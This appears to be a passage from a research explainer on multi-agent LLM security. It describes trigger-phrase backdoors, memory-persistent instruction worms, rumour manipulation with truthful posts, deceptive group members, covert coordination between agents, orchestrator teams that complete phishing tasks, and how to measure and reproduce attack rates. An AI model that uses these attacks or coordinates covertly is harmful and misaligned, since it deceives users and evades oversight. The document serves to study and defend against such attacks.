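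The test's design accounts for part of the increase. Arif and colleagues say that the attacker can't change how the system routes tasks, but by tuning ρ they let the attacker choose how strongly the phrase attracts a query to the compromised agent. A real attacker would have to find a phrase that had this effect. The hidden instruction was also meant to be harmless on its own. Arif and colleagues describe activations by the phrase or the instruction alone as near zero, but in some cases the instruction alone triggered the marker in up to half of the runs.

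The experiment is still good evidence that two parts can do more together than either does separately. It is weaker evidence that each part would pass an inspection, since ordinary testing could reveal an instruction that misfires half the time. The marker shows only that the compromised agent followed its hidden instruction, not that any user lost money or data.

### True reports that mislead a group

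To defeat a vote between agents, an attacker has to mislead most of the voters. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can do this using only true statements. The attack system chose truthful posts about six real news events and ordered them to suggest an unproven rumour. One set of posts described hostages in a Sydney café and gave a count of 13 people. The agent reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't establish who the count included.

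A follow-up in November, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,090 rumours and 14 models. For each rumour, five copies of the same model read the posts separately and wrote a report without knowing which rumour the attackers had in mind. Each copy then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. On average, proprietary models accepted 74.4% of the rumours, and models with public weights accepted 70.3%.

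Neither of the two safeguards tested helped much. When the five copies voted, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that could read the posts and the five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

A vote reduces errors only if the voters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If five analysts each accepted a rumour 72% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would accept it about 86% of the time, so voting would increase errors. The measured rates with voting stayed close to those of single agents. This suggests that the mistakes clustered, with some sets of posts misleading nearly all the copies and others misleading few.

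These rates measure unsupported conclusions, not all of which are false. The first paper drew its targets from rumours labelled false or unverified, and some of the inferences look reasonable. In one example, the posts report that an aircraft's radar signal was lost and then mention a time of 9:39. The rumour is that the aircraft disappeared from radar at 9:39, which many careful readers would also infer.

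Teamwork among the attackers may also have mattered. For the rumours about the Charlie Hebdo attack, acceptance was 77.0% when one agent wrote the story, another arranged the posts and a third demanded revisions, compared with 26.8% when a single agent did everything from one prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to specialisation and cooperation, but only the team went through rounds of revision, so part of the gain may come from the extra work.

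An attacker who controls one member of a group can use it to lie to the others. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups in which each member sees only part of the evidence and the group has to work out what happened. It compared the same group with an honest key member and with a lying one, while the second most important member gave the same truthful testimony in both cases. With Grok-4.5 as the model, the lie reduced the share of runs in which a majority found the truth by 79 percentage points. Grok-4.5 was the best model in the honest group and the worst in the deceived one, so skill at combining evidence didn't protect it.

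About 85% of the final gap between the honest and deceived groups was already there after the first exchange of testimony. Later discussion mostly moved the groups further in the same direction. A longer debate may therefore do little to correct a false statement that arrives early.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents may also coordinate secretly through messages that look ordinary, so that opinions that seem independent come from the same source.

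### Why the limit is one third

Classical theory requires *n* > 3*f* to guarantee agreement among *n* members when up to *f* are faulty. For example, with seven members, up to two may be faulty. An honest member must be able to decide after hearing from five, counting itself, because the faulty ones may never reply. But the two missing members could be honest ones with slow connections, in which case two of the five answers could be false and only three honest.

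In general, if *f* of *n* members are faulty, a member must be able to decide from only *n* − *f* answers, of which at least *n* − 2*f* are honest. The honest answers are certain to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, that is, if *n* > 3*f*. If three of the seven members are faulty, a member has to decide from four answers, and possibly only one of them is honest.

This guarantee covers only agreement, so a correctly working protocol will let honest members agree on a false belief if they all start with it. None of the five analysts in Hu and colleagues' tests was malicious, so the classical theory would have counted no faulty members.

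The theory also needs a limit on *f* that holds in practice. Such a limit is plausible when faults have separate causes, such as a broken disk in one machine and a break-in at another. Suppose each of seven agents has a 10% chance of falling for a certain text. If their chances are independent, three or more will fall for it only about 2.6% of the time. If all seven run on the same model and always react alike, all seven will fall for it together 10% of the time.

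Using different models should help, but agents that read the same material still aren't independent. Hu and colleagues prepared all their posts with GPT-4.1-mini, and the posts also misled models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Agents can also share a prompt or a search tool, as Yang and colleagues point out.

### Private data in internal messages

Agents can share too much information even without an attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that, while preparing an appointment confirmation, sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent that only had to verify something. Someone who checked the confirmation sent to the patient would have found nothing wrong.

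Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each includes private data and a list of the items the task requires. A coordinator agent divides the work between other agents. The researchers count a leak when a private item that isn't on the list appears in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer. They analysed 4,979 runs using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old models.

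| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, several agents | 68.9% |

The final answers leaked less private data when several agents did the work, perhaps because the agent writing the answer handled less of that data. But almost every run that leaked data did so in the internal messages.

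El Yagoubi and colleagues found a leak in 68.9% of runs, but a check of the final answer alone would catch it in 27.2% of runs. Such a check therefore misses about 61% of the runs with a leak. The paper's summary says it misses 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is a share of all runs, so the summary understates the finding.

The definition of a leak is strict, however. A medical record that passes between two agents in the same hospital counts, even if no outsider sees it. The researchers base this on the principle of data minimisation in privacy law, under which an organisation should limit sharing even among its own staff. They also accept that a fair comparison with a single agent, which has no other agents to message, must look only at the final answer. By that measure, the multi-agent system did better.

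The harm from an internal leak depends on who runs the agent that receives it. The filter company's price limit can probably pass between its own agents without much damage, but it would probably do more damage if it reached the supplier's agent.

### How the layout changes an attack's reach

Yang and colleagues cite a study called NetSafe as evidence that topology, the layout of connections between agents, affects how far an attack travels. The layout determines how many steps separate two agents and which agents a message must pass through. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time. In a chain, an attack reaches the agent five steps away in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). In a star, an attack that starts at an outer agent reaches any other outer agent in two steps, through the centre, and succeeds in 64% of cases, while one that starts at the centre needs only one step and succeeds in 80%.

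An attack therefore crosses a star more easily than a long chain, but the star's centre is an obvious place for a check because all messages pass through it. MESA, another study that Yang and colleagues cite, removes or hides individual connections to find which matter most for security.

The experiments don't support a general ranking of layouts. In Arif and colleagues' test, before any tuning, the branching network was the most vulnerable layout for Gemma-2B, with an attack success rate of 40%, and the least vulnerable for Mistral-7B, with a rate of 10%. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the same design can raise or lower the risk depending on the models, the agents' roles and what needs protection.

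Two benchmarks vary more than the connections between agents. PEAR examines the effect of giving agents separate roles, according to Yang and colleagues, so it considers an attacked agent's job as well as which agents it can reach. TAMAS, by Kavathekar and colleagues (2025), covers a range of scenarios, attack types and tool arrangements. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations between agents, notes that TAMAS treats privacy as one risk among many. TAMAS is therefore more useful for seeing whether a weakness appears in many settings than for following one kind of leak through a system.

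### How memory keeps an attack going

An instruction saved to an agent's files can take effect again after every restart, while a message takes effect only once. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials. The instructions stayed in the rule file throughout every trial, and the agents carried them out after 78–90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection. When the researchers ran the agents in a sealed environment that discarded file changes after each session, the instructions never reached the permanent rule file and the spread stopped.

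Memory also changes the calculation of when spread dies out. The simple version gives each infected agent one round in which to infect others. An agent that has saved the instructions can try again in the next round, unless someone has cleaned it up. If people clean a share γ of the infected agents in each round, the number of infections is multiplied by about

(1 + *kp*)(1 − γ)

per round while most agents are still uninfected. With five contacts and 5% of agents cleaned each round, this falls below 1 only if fewer than about 1% of attempts succeed. Without memory, the limit was 20%. To get back to 20%, people would have to clean half of all infected agents in every round.

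Zhang and colleagues used a model of this kind to project infections among 40,000 OpenClaw agents with five contacts each. When people cleaned 5% of the infected agents per round, infections levelled off at 95–97% of all agents, depending on the language model. When they cleaned half per round, infections levelled off at 37–58%. Infections died out only when people cleaned half per round and each agent had a single contact. The paper gives two estimates of how long MiniMax-M2.5 agents would take to approach saturation, about five rounds and seven or eight. The longer estimate fits the formula better, since a single infected agent could lead to at most about 3,800 infections among the 40,000 agents in five rounds.

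The projection treats all agents as equally connected and equally easy to infect, so its percentages are rough. Its conclusion about memory is more reliable, because it follows from the fact that a saved instruction gives an attacker repeated chances.

An attack can spread through shared memory even if the agents never exchange messages. If the filter company's agents all read supplier details from one record, a false account number in it reaches every agent that looks it up. A diagram of who messages whom might not show this connection. Some agents can also create new ones during a task. *When Child Inherits*, another study that Yang and colleagues cite, looks at new agents that inherit their creator's saved information or permissions. Deleting the agent that first received the malicious text would leave its descendants in place.

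## How can a test show that interaction between agents caused a failure?

To show that interaction between agents caused a failure, testers have to run the same attack with the interaction removed or changed and compare the results. Suppose a false account number in a supplier's data sheet leads the filter company's purchasing agent to request a payment, and the payment agent sends the money. This doesn't show that having two agents made the attack possible, because a single agent that read the same data sheet and could also pay might have sent the money just as often.

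The answer affects how the company should fix the problem. If a single agent fails just as often, rearranging the agents probably won't help, and the company needs a more resistant model or a limit on what any agent can pay. If only the team fails, the company should look at what its agents pass to one another.

### Four roles that interaction can play

Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases. A failure is inherited if it stays much the same when testers remove the interaction. It is amplified if it can happen without interaction, but interaction makes it more likely, longer lasting or more harmful, or lets it reach more agents or stronger permissions. It is created by combination if it appears only when agents or steps are combined. In the fourth case, the failure only makes sense among several agents, such as secret price-fixing, which takes at least two sellers.

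| Role of interaction | Invented example | Suitable comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited | An agent obeys planted text as often alone as in a team | The same attack on a matched single agent |
| Amplified | An agent sometimes obeys planted text alone, but does so more often in a team | The same attack on a matched single agent |
| Created by combination | One agent can read customer records and another can send email, and the records leak only when they work together | Each part alone, then both together |
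| Meaningful only among several agents | Two suppliers' agents secretly agree on a high price | The same agents, with one change in how they deal with each other |

A study that counts only successful attacks can miss ways that interaction makes the harm worse. For example, a single agent and a team might accept a false account number equally often during one purchase, but the number might stay in the team's shared records and misdirect next month's payment as well. The comparison has to measure the kind of harm that interaction is thought to increase.

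To test whether interaction causes price-fixing between two sellers, testers can keep both and change whether they can exchange messages before quoting a price. Removing one seller would be uninformative, because price-fixing requires at least two and the failure rate would fall to zero by definition. *When Truth Is Distributed* also changed a condition rather than removing an agent. It kept a group the same and made its key member either honest or deceptive.

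### How many studies make the comparison

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 study at least one inherited or amplified failure, for which the natural comparison is a single agent. Only six of the 21 make that comparison. The other 15 test attacks only on multi-agent systems, sometimes in several configurations. They show that an attack works under the tested conditions, but not whether a single agent would have failed too.

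In 36 works, the failure under study has no meaningful single-agent counterpart. Twelve of these vary the relation between agents that the failure depends on, and the other 24 have some other control or no clear comparison of this kind. At least 13 works belong to both this group of 36 and the group of 21, so the two counts can't be added to give a total for the field.

Thirty-nine of the 44 studies test at least two conditions, but that doesn't mean they isolate interaction. In the survey's list of individual works, eight studies have a single agent as their strongest comparison, and 15 have different relations among agents. The other 16 vary only an attack, a component or a defence. A2ASecBench, for example, ran attacks with and without a filter, which measures the filter's effect but not how the agents affect one another.

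The audit probably understates the controlled evidence a little. It covers only works that are mainly evaluations, so it leaves out some papers in the survey that have useful controls but mainly propose an attack or compare designs. Two of them appear below. Still, most of the audited studies that needed a single-agent comparison didn't have one.

### An example with 200 runs

Suppose the filter company tests a planted account number on two systems. In one, a single agent reads the supplier's documents, checks the order and pays. In the other, a purchasing agent, a checking agent and a payment agent share the work, and all three can open the documents. A run counts as a failure if the money goes to the false account. In this invented example, the single agent fails in 100 of 200 runs (50%) and the team in 124 of 200 (62%).

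The difference is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the company repeated the test, is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the difference, so it runs from about 2 to 22 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the team's true disadvantage could be almost negligible or close to twice the measured figure. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and it covers only random variation between them. It doesn't show what caused the difference.

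The company could then test the same team with every message between the agents replaced by neutral text, such as a note that a step is finished. The agents, tools and documents stay the same, and so does the number of calls to the model. The payment agent can still pay, because it can read the account number in the documents. The result would narrow down the cause:

- About 100 failures would suggest that the extra failures depend on what the agents tell one another.
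- About 124 would suggest that the content of the messages isn't responsible and that something else about the team is.
- About 112 would leave the question open. The difference from the full team would be 6 points, with an interval from about −4 to 16, so the messages might explain none of the extra failures or all of them. The company would need about 1,050 runs of each team for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.
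- Far fewer than 100, say 70, would suggest that the messages cause failures while other features of the team prevent some.
- Far more than 124, say 150, would suggest that the messages had been preventing failures, perhaps because the checking agent warned the payment agent.

A low count could also mean that the agents no longer manage to pay anyone, so the company would also have to check that all three systems can complete ordinary orders. It could also make a smaller change by correcting only the false account number wherever it appears in a message. If failures then fell, the company would know that the false number had caused failures by being passed on in messages.

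### Other differences between an agent and a team

A team may fail more often than a single agent because it meets the attack more often. In the example, the single agent reads the data sheet and falls for the attack half the time. Suppose two members of the team read the sheet independently, and one falls for the attack 50% of the time and the other 24%. If either mistake is enough to misdirect the payment, the team would fail with probability 1 − 0.50 × 0.76 = 0.62, which is the measured rate, even though neither agent influenced the other. The company could check this by showing the data sheet to only one member of the team, or by making the single agent read it twice.

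Teams also tend to call the model more often, and each call is another chance to make a mistake or notice the attack. A fair comparison would give the single agent as many calls, for instance by having it plan, check and revise in separate steps. Hu and colleagues did not do this when they compared a team of attackers with a single attacker, because only the team revised its work.

Tools and context usually change too. A single agent normally has every tool and sees the whole task, while each member of a team may have only one tool and a short instruction. If the team fails more often, the cause could be the short instructions rather than the presence of other agents. Testers could check this by having one agent do the task in separate sessions, letting it see only what one team member would see in each.

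Yang and colleagues note that such features often change together. For example, switching from a central coordinator to a chain may change which agents see the task, which tools each agent can use and which agents can stop a mistake. They recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that changed with it.

### Testing the parts of an attack

Arif and colleagues used a suitable comparison for a failure created by combination. They ran their system with both the phrase in the user's request and the remote agent's hidden instruction, with each alone and with neither. The contribution of the combination can then be calculated from the four success rates:

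rate with both − rate with the phrase alone − rate with the instruction alone + rate with neither

If the attack succeeded in 60% of runs with both parts and never otherwise, combining the parts would add 60 percentage points to the success rate. If the hidden instruction alone succeeded in 50% of runs, as it did in the worst cases, combining them would add only 10. A high success rate with both parts therefore doesn't by itself show that the combination caused the failures, and each configuration needs its own controls.

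The four conditions test whether the phrase and the instruction work together, but they don't test whether the attack needs several agents. Both parts meet inside the one compromised agent, and the rest of the system only affects whether the phrase gets there. Arif and colleagues approximate the chance of success as

P(the phrase reaches the compromised agent) × P(the instruction then takes effect)

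If a user wrote directly to the compromised agent, the first probability would be 1, so under this formula the attack is less likely to succeed against the team than against that agent alone. The attacker may gain concealment from the team, because each part may look harmless. A fifth condition, in which the user sends the phrase directly to the compromised agent, would show how much the routing reduces the success rate.

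### Removing and altering links

Testers can also change the connections between agents. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) did this with systems for customer service, software development and debate, using eight topologies and five models with public weights. Some tests removed one link at a time. Others kept the link but replaced its messages with filler that suited the sender's role and carried no information, like the neutral text in the example above. Filler is the better control for message content, because removing a link also changes how many messages an agent receives.

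Yang and colleagues cite these tests as an example of a comparison that varies a relation between agents. But the tests measured the system's accuracy on ordinary tasks, without an attack. They show which links the agents' normal work depends on, and an attack may depend on different links.

To isolate the effect of attacks, Li and colleagues ran each task normally, then again with the messages on one link rewritten to contain relevant but false information. They kept the model, topology and attacker's aim the same. They counted an attack as successful if the system got the task right in the normal run and wrong in the altered one.

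In customer service, the success rate for a single link averaged about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where every agent can write to every other. In debate, the average reached only about 7%. The researchers attribute the gap to what the agents can check. Each customer-service agent sees only the records its role requires, so a false message about a customer's purchase may be the only information the supervisor has. In the debates, every agent has the original question and can notice a wrong answer.

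Links within a system also differed in how many successful attacks they accounted for. In customer service, the most damaging fifth accounted for 59%. The tests on ordinary tasks helped to identify these links when Li and colleagues combined the results with measures of each link's position in the network. The top 10% of links in the resulting ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random and 39.6% for the best possible choice. So, at least in customer service, the links that matter for ordinary work are often the ones where false information does the most damage.

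This is good evidence that where false information enters a system affects the outcome. It doesn't show that a team is more vulnerable than a single agent, because the link tests didn't include a single agent for comparison. The low rate for the mesh is an average over its links. A mesh of five agents has 20 links and a chain of five has four, so an attacker who can choose where to enter has more options in the mesh. To find which links a particular attack depends on, testers could repeat the same attack, replace the messages on one link at a time with filler, and count how many attacks still succeed.

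### One agent against twelve kinds of team

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with twelve arrangements of several agents. The attacker is a user who asks the system to do something harmful, such as send a fraudulent email. The tasks come from three benchmarks written for single agents: BrowserART (100 harmful tasks in a web browser), RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code) and OS-Harm (44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer). The researchers kept the task wording and scoring rules fixed.

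The table shows the share of harmful tasks that nine of the arrangements completed with GPT-4o, the study's main model. In the first three teams, a planner works with one executor that carries out the actions. In the next three, an orchestrator assigns work to specialists, each with some of the tools. The last two have four specialists and no orchestrator.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
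| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and executor, general plan | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Planner and executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Planner and executor, one step at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
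| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser, all three pairs of planner and executor completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, and so did the mesh. The drop from 10% to 5% could still be chance, since the calculation from the 200-run example gives an interval from 12 points lower to 2 points higher. The refusals are stronger evidence that some teams were safer. The single agent refused 75% of the harmful requests while planning, and the pair with a general plan refused 94%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

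The increase with two specialists is also too large to attribute to chance. Their completion rate on harmful browser tasks was 28 percentage points higher than the single agent's, with an interval from about 17 to 39 points. They also did slightly better on ordinary ones (95.2% against 92.9%), so a developer who tested only usefulness would have preferred the more dangerous design.

Hagag and colleagues think specialist agents comply because they can't see the purpose of the task. Each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only what the orchestrator writes to it. In one case, a single agent refused to write a phishing email, but an orchestrator with four specialists sent it. The specialists, each acting on a short instruction, filled in the address, subject and text, then clicked "send".

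This explains why the specialists seldom refused, but not why the orchestrator refused less often. The orchestrator receives the user's whole request, yet refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to between 40% and 45% when it had specialists. Working one step at a time doesn't fully explain the drop either, because the planner that directed a single executor in this way refused 82% of requests. The orchestrator's instructions describe a team and tell it to choose a specialist, and this wording may have reduced refusals. To test this, researchers could give a single agent similar instructions and all the tools.

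The topologies compared differ in more than how their agents are connected. The star has an orchestrator and four specialists, while the chain and the mesh have only the specialists. Agents in the mesh can also see the overall goal, and Hagag and colleagues suggest this is why the mesh refused more browser tasks than the star. If so, the difference in refusals comes from what the agents know about the task rather than from how they are connected.

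The memory tests are better controlled because the researchers kept the agents and connections fixed and changed only whether each agent could see the others' actions and reasoning. With GPT-4o, sharing memory raised the share of malicious code requests that the star completed from 17.5% to 23.8% and lowered the mesh's share from 20.6% to 15.0%. Both changes could be due to chance, as could the smaller changes in the browser tests and the changes in the desktop tests, where a single task shifts the result by more than two percentage points.

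Hagag and colleagues conclude that teams were more vulnerable than a single agent in most configurations, but this result depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, the team was more vulnerable in 27 of the 36 comparisons across the three benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models in the study, the team was more vulnerable in 12 of 36 comparisons, equally vulnerable in 20 and less vulnerable in four. Many of the ties occurred because GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser and code tasks in any arrangement.

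The four comparisons in which GPT-5.4 did better as a team all come from the desktop tasks. The single agent completed five of the harmful tasks there (11.4%), while the mesh and an orchestrator with four specialists each completed three (6.8%). This small difference is weak evidence that the teams were safer. The single agent also completed 42% of ordinary desktop tasks, while these two teams completed 28% and 22%, so the teams may have done less harm partly because they were worse at using the computer. The planner that directed its executor one step at a time in the browser is a better example of a safer team, because with GPT-4o it completed as many ordinary tasks as the single agent.

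Hagag and colleagues tested only users who openly ask for something harmful, not planted instructions, poisoned memory or hostile agents inside the system. A design that refuses harmful requests well could still spread a false account number, so the table doesn't show which design would best protect the filter company from a dishonest supplier.

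## Why are attack rates hard to reproduce and compare?

Suppose the filter company plants a false account number in a supplier's data sheet, and its agents send money to that account in 12 of 20 runs. A month later it repeats the test and counts 9, a drop that chance alone could explain. A supplier then reports that the same attack succeeds only 12% of the time against its own agents. That rate may not be comparable with the filter company's, because the supplier may have counted compromised agents instead of misdirected payments.

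### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Researchers use "deterministic" for three properties of a test. The agents' behaviour is deterministic if the same inputs always lead to the same actions. A replay is deterministic if testers can restore a recorded run exactly. A judging rule is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same record. A test can have any of these properties without the others.

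*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) uses both a program and a language model to judge results. The program determines from the system's logs how much money the agent lost and whether the attack succeeded, so the same log always gives the same result. The language model judges when the agent recognised the attack and whether it falsely claimed to have done something, such as calling the police. Even the program's results can change if the agent repeats the task, because it may act differently.

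In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a single agent does tasks such as banking or travel booking and encounters planted instructions. They replayed each run up to the point where the agent first read the planted text, and checked that the rebuilt prompt was identical to the original. Then they let the agent continue several times from that point. If the agent obeyed the text in some continuations but not in others, the outcome was not yet settled when it read the text.

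They measured how much of the outcome was already settled by then:

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ is the overall share of continuations in which it obeys. V is 1 if the agent always obeys from some starting points and never from the others, and 0 if the chance is the same from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 when the model acted directly and 0.62 when it first wrote out its reasoning, so an exact replay doesn't make a reasoning agent's decision repeatable.

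### Why a second run can differ

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can set the model's temperature to zero so that it always takes the most probable token, but its output can still vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order of the calculations, which can vary with the hardware or with how many requests a server handles together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may change.

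Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured how much verdicts vary between identical runs. When a server at temperature zero handled one request at a time, repeating a run on the same server changed no verdicts. When the server handled requests in batches, identical repeats changed 1.4–6.3% of the verdicts for four agents. In one test, two copies of the server with the same settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts, probably because they rounded numbers differently, though the researchers didn't isolate the cause. Testers have less control over models that run on the developer's own servers, where identical repeats changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

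When agents write to one another, results can also vary with the order in which messages arrive. If two suppliers' offers reach the purchasing agent within a second of each other, the first may affect how the agent reads the second. A network delay could then affect whether the agent trusts the offer with the false account number.

Tests run months apart may also involve different software, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. Such an update may be why Han's attack on OpenClaw worked much more often the second time. Websites and tools change too. If the supplier corrects its data sheet between two tests, the second test no longer contains the attack.

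Some studies use a language model as the attacker, and it may write a persuasive message in one run and a clumsy one in the next. Many also use a language model to judge the results. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) checked the judge in *ORBIT*, their framework for testing multi-agent systems, on about 1,300 decisions. It agreed with its own earlier verdicts 95.4% of the time and with a second model 92.5% of the time. It agreed with a human grader on 91% of 100 samples, but they used only one grader, so they couldn't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

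Judging errors of this size matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack actually succeeds in 10% of runs, and the judge misclassifies 9% of the successes and 9% of the failures. The measured rate would be 0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.09, or about 17%. More runs would reduce the random variation in that figure but would not correct the overestimate.

### How many runs are enough?

If an attack succeeds in a share p of n runs, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true success rate:

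(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The filter company's 12 successes in 20 runs give an interval of about 39% to 78%, and the 9 successes a month later give about 26% to 66%. The intervals overlap so much that the company has no good evidence of a change. The same 60% success rate over 200 runs, or 120 successes, would give a narrower interval of 53% to 67%.

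The simpler formula for a 95% confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails when an attack never succeeds. For 0 successes in 20 runs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance that the attack could work. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 16%. Hagag and colleagues report Wilson intervals for all their rates.

Repeating one task and adding more tasks reduce different kinds of error. Twenty runs with the same data sheet show how often that data sheet misleads the agents, but a differently worded one might mislead them much more or less often. A benchmark that runs 400 tasks once each gives a better average, but its verdict on any single task may be due to chance. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task agreed in 90–99% of cases when agents acted without written reasoning and in 65–94% when they reasoned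 first. On three of the four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3 to 11 runs per task for the majority verdict to be right with 90% probability. The reliability of single-task verdicts matters especially to anyone who uses them to train or grade an attack detector.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payments by agents, ran the same recorded attacks against every model it tested. In one group of tests, models made 140 payments to recipients that the agent's permissions didn't allow. The payments came from 24 of 790 attack sessions, and 67 came from a single session. They are therefore much weaker evidence than 140 independent successes, and the benchmark groups results by session when it calculates its intervals.

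Comparing two systems can take more attack scenarios than a benchmark contains. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calculates that a test needs 62 scenarios for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack rate from 60% to 35%. Shaw's own benchmark has 43, so if it shows no difference between two defences, the test may have been too small to detect one.

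An average can also hide how unreliable an agent is over repeated use. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent security, estimates the chance that k trials of a task all succeed. If c of n trials succeeded, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The filter company's agents resisted the attack in 8 of 20 runs. The estimated chance that they would resist it in three orders in a row is C(8, 3) / C(20, 3) = 56 / 1,140, or about 5%. For a company that places an order every week, this is more useful to know than the 40% of single runs in which the agents resisted.

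### When a reproducible result depends on an arbitrary detail

Bounite and Iklassov's study, published in November 2026, examines a problem that repeating a test doesn't reveal: the results can be identical every time yet depend on a detail that has nothing to do with security. They call such details content-free state, which includes the order in which a program lists an agent's tools, the copy of the server that runs the model, and the rule for scoring a run that crashed. A claim such as "this defence lowers the attack rate" mentions none of these, so none of them should affect whether it appears true.

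Most of their experiments use Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests single agents. Each of its 400 cases gives an agent two ordinary tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent uses that tool and the attacker's goal appears in the record. In one case, an agent acting as a psychological counsellor resisted the attack in one run and failed in another, on the same server with the same model, task and tools. Only the hash seed differed, a number that Python draws at random each time a program starts. ASB puts the tool names into a Python set, which has no fixed order, so the seed determined the order in which the agent saw them. The attacker's tool came last in one run and first in the other.

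For all seven open models tested, runs with the same seed gave identical verdicts. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate showed little of this change, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. It varied by at most 5 percentage points for any model. For Gemma-3-27B, 7% of the verdicts differed between two seeds, but the success rate was 8.2% both times.

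The evidence that tool order was the cause is strong. The researchers made 20,770 comparisons, each time running one case under two seeds. In 5,439 comparisons, the two seeds happened to produce the same tool order, and the verdict never changed. All 1,313 changed verdicts occurred when the order differed.

Sorting the tools alphabetically would make their order repeatable, but it would also favour the attacker. The names of ASB's attack tools begin with a capital letter and those of its ordinary tools are in lower case, so computers would normally sort the attack tools first. With Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded in sorted order and 118 in reverse order, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B looked equally vulnerable in reverse order, but in sorted order the attack success rate was 12.6 points higher for Llama.

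The order of information also affected language models that decide whether to allow an agent's action. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such judges 98 proposed actions, with the same evidence in different orders. Six of the judges changed their decision on 17–91% of the actions, and the most stable one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Repeating the evidence in the same order rarely changed a decision. These judges approve actions in advance, so the figures don't carry over directly to judges that score a finished run, but the same check would be easy to run on those.

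### Reproducible and attributable

Fixing the random seed lets a repeat give the same result, but it also hides how much the result would change with another seed. Bounite and Iklassov attribute an effect to a defence only if it is larger than any effect the measured content-free state could have produced.

The TARE method has five steps. Testers declare which details shouldn't matter, remove those they can, measure how many verdicts change when the remaining details vary, attribute an effect only if it is larger than the change those details cause, and report all of this with the result. In the main test of attribution, testers run the undefended and the defended agent with two seeds each. The share of verdicts that changes between seeds is m₁ for the undefended agent and m₂ for the defended one. Testers attribute an effect to the defence only if it exceeds m₁ + m₂ with both seeds.

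Adding the shares of verdicts that a change of seed alters, with and without the defence, gives a worst-case margin for the defence's effect. Each changed verdict among 400 moves the attack success rate by 1/400, so the rate moves by the full share only if all the changes go in the same direction. For example, repeating the user's task after each tool result (the "sandwich" defence) lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Changing the seed altered 59 of the undefended agent's verdicts and 44 of the defended agent's, so the margin was (59 + 44) / 400, or about 25.8 points. Both reductions were far smaller than this margin, so they can't be attributed to the defence.

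The researchers tested three defences on each of six agents and could attribute a change in the attack rate to the defence in five of the 18 combinations. A warning around the user's task lowered the rate for three agents. Delimiters marking the start and end of the task lowered it by about 8 points for one agent and raised it by 18 to 20 points for another. The researchers could not attribute any change to the sandwich defence.

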